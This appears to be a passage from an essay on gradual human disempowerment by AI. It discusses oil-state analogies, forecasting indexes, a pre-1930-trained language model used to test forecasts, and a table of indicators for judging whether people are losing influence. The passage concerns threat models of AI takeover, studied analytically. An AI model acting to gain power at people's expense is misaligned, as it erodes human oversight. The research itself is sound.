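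These countries also show that rulers may look after people whose work they don't need, at least when those people are few and money is plentiful. It is less clear whether a government would do the same for an entire population. AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, because oil states such as Norway still need people for most other work. But most oil states had weak parliaments or none when the money arrived, whereas AI is arriving in countries with long-established courts, parties and elections. Haber and Menaldo's results give some reason to hope that such institutions would last.

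### Measuring influence

Most of the figures people collect measure how much AI is doing, not how much influence people have lost. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the shift to AI agents. It combines several, including corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024), the share of firms using it, the number of industrial robots and the electricity that data centres consume. All of these could rise while people became more powerful, as a programmer does when AI lets her build things she could not build before. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats it as an open question whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it.

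Duvenaud said in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He considered the problem very hard. To say that a group has lost influence, researchers must define what it wants and estimate what would have happened if it had wanted something else. In July 2026, Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI and threats to American democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

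*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index that combines forecasts on Metaculus. It covered 153 questions at the time, such as whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Forecasters gave that a 3.5% chance, and the index rises when such probabilities rise. This method can detect a danger before it appears in official statistics. But a forecast may prompt people to act, as Jedlička would expect, and if they prevented the danger, the forecast would later look mistaken.

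To test how reliable such forecasts are, Duvenaud is helping to train a language model only on text written before 1930. The researchers can ask it to predict the headlines of 1940 and compare its predictions with the real ones. If a prompting method predicts the past well, they can use it with a current model to forecast the 2030s.

Political scientists can roughly measure public influence by how often governments do what most people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002 in this way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on the outcome once they accounted for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich citizens usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way anyway. The study also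 gives reason not to assume that people had a lot of influence before AI. Researchers would have to repeat it every few years to see whether the public was losing influence.

The table suggests readings that would strengthen each side. The thresholds are rough, and no single row would be enough.

| Measure | Period | Would support the sceptics | Would support Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
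| Employment of young people in exposed jobs | 5 years | The gap closes as firms create new junior roles | The gap widens and reaches workers in their thirties and forties |
| Labour share | 10 years | It stays within 2 or 3 points of today's level | It falls by 10 points or more in several rich countries |
| Planted errors that officials catch | 3 years | They catch as many as before | They catch fewer as AI handles more cases |
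| A week's work without AI in a hospital or ministry | Every year for 5 years | Staff manage it each time | Staff manage less each year |
| Match between laws and majority opinion | 10 years or more | It stays the same or improves | It weakens, especially on limits to AI |

A falling labour share would be less worrying if ordinary people owned much of the AI, so statisticians would also need to track who receives the profits. The five-year measures should cover at least one recession and recovery, because firms often cut junior jobs in a downturn and bring them back later.

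Kulveit and colleagues predict what happens once AI can do most jobs, so steady readings until 2031 would not refute them if AI still could not do most jobs by then. Translation and programming offer an earlier test because AI is already good at both. If translators and programmers keep their pay and their influence over how employers use AI, even where it outperforms them, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. If they lose both while their customers are satisfied with the results, other professions will have a reason to bargain before AI becomes good at their work.
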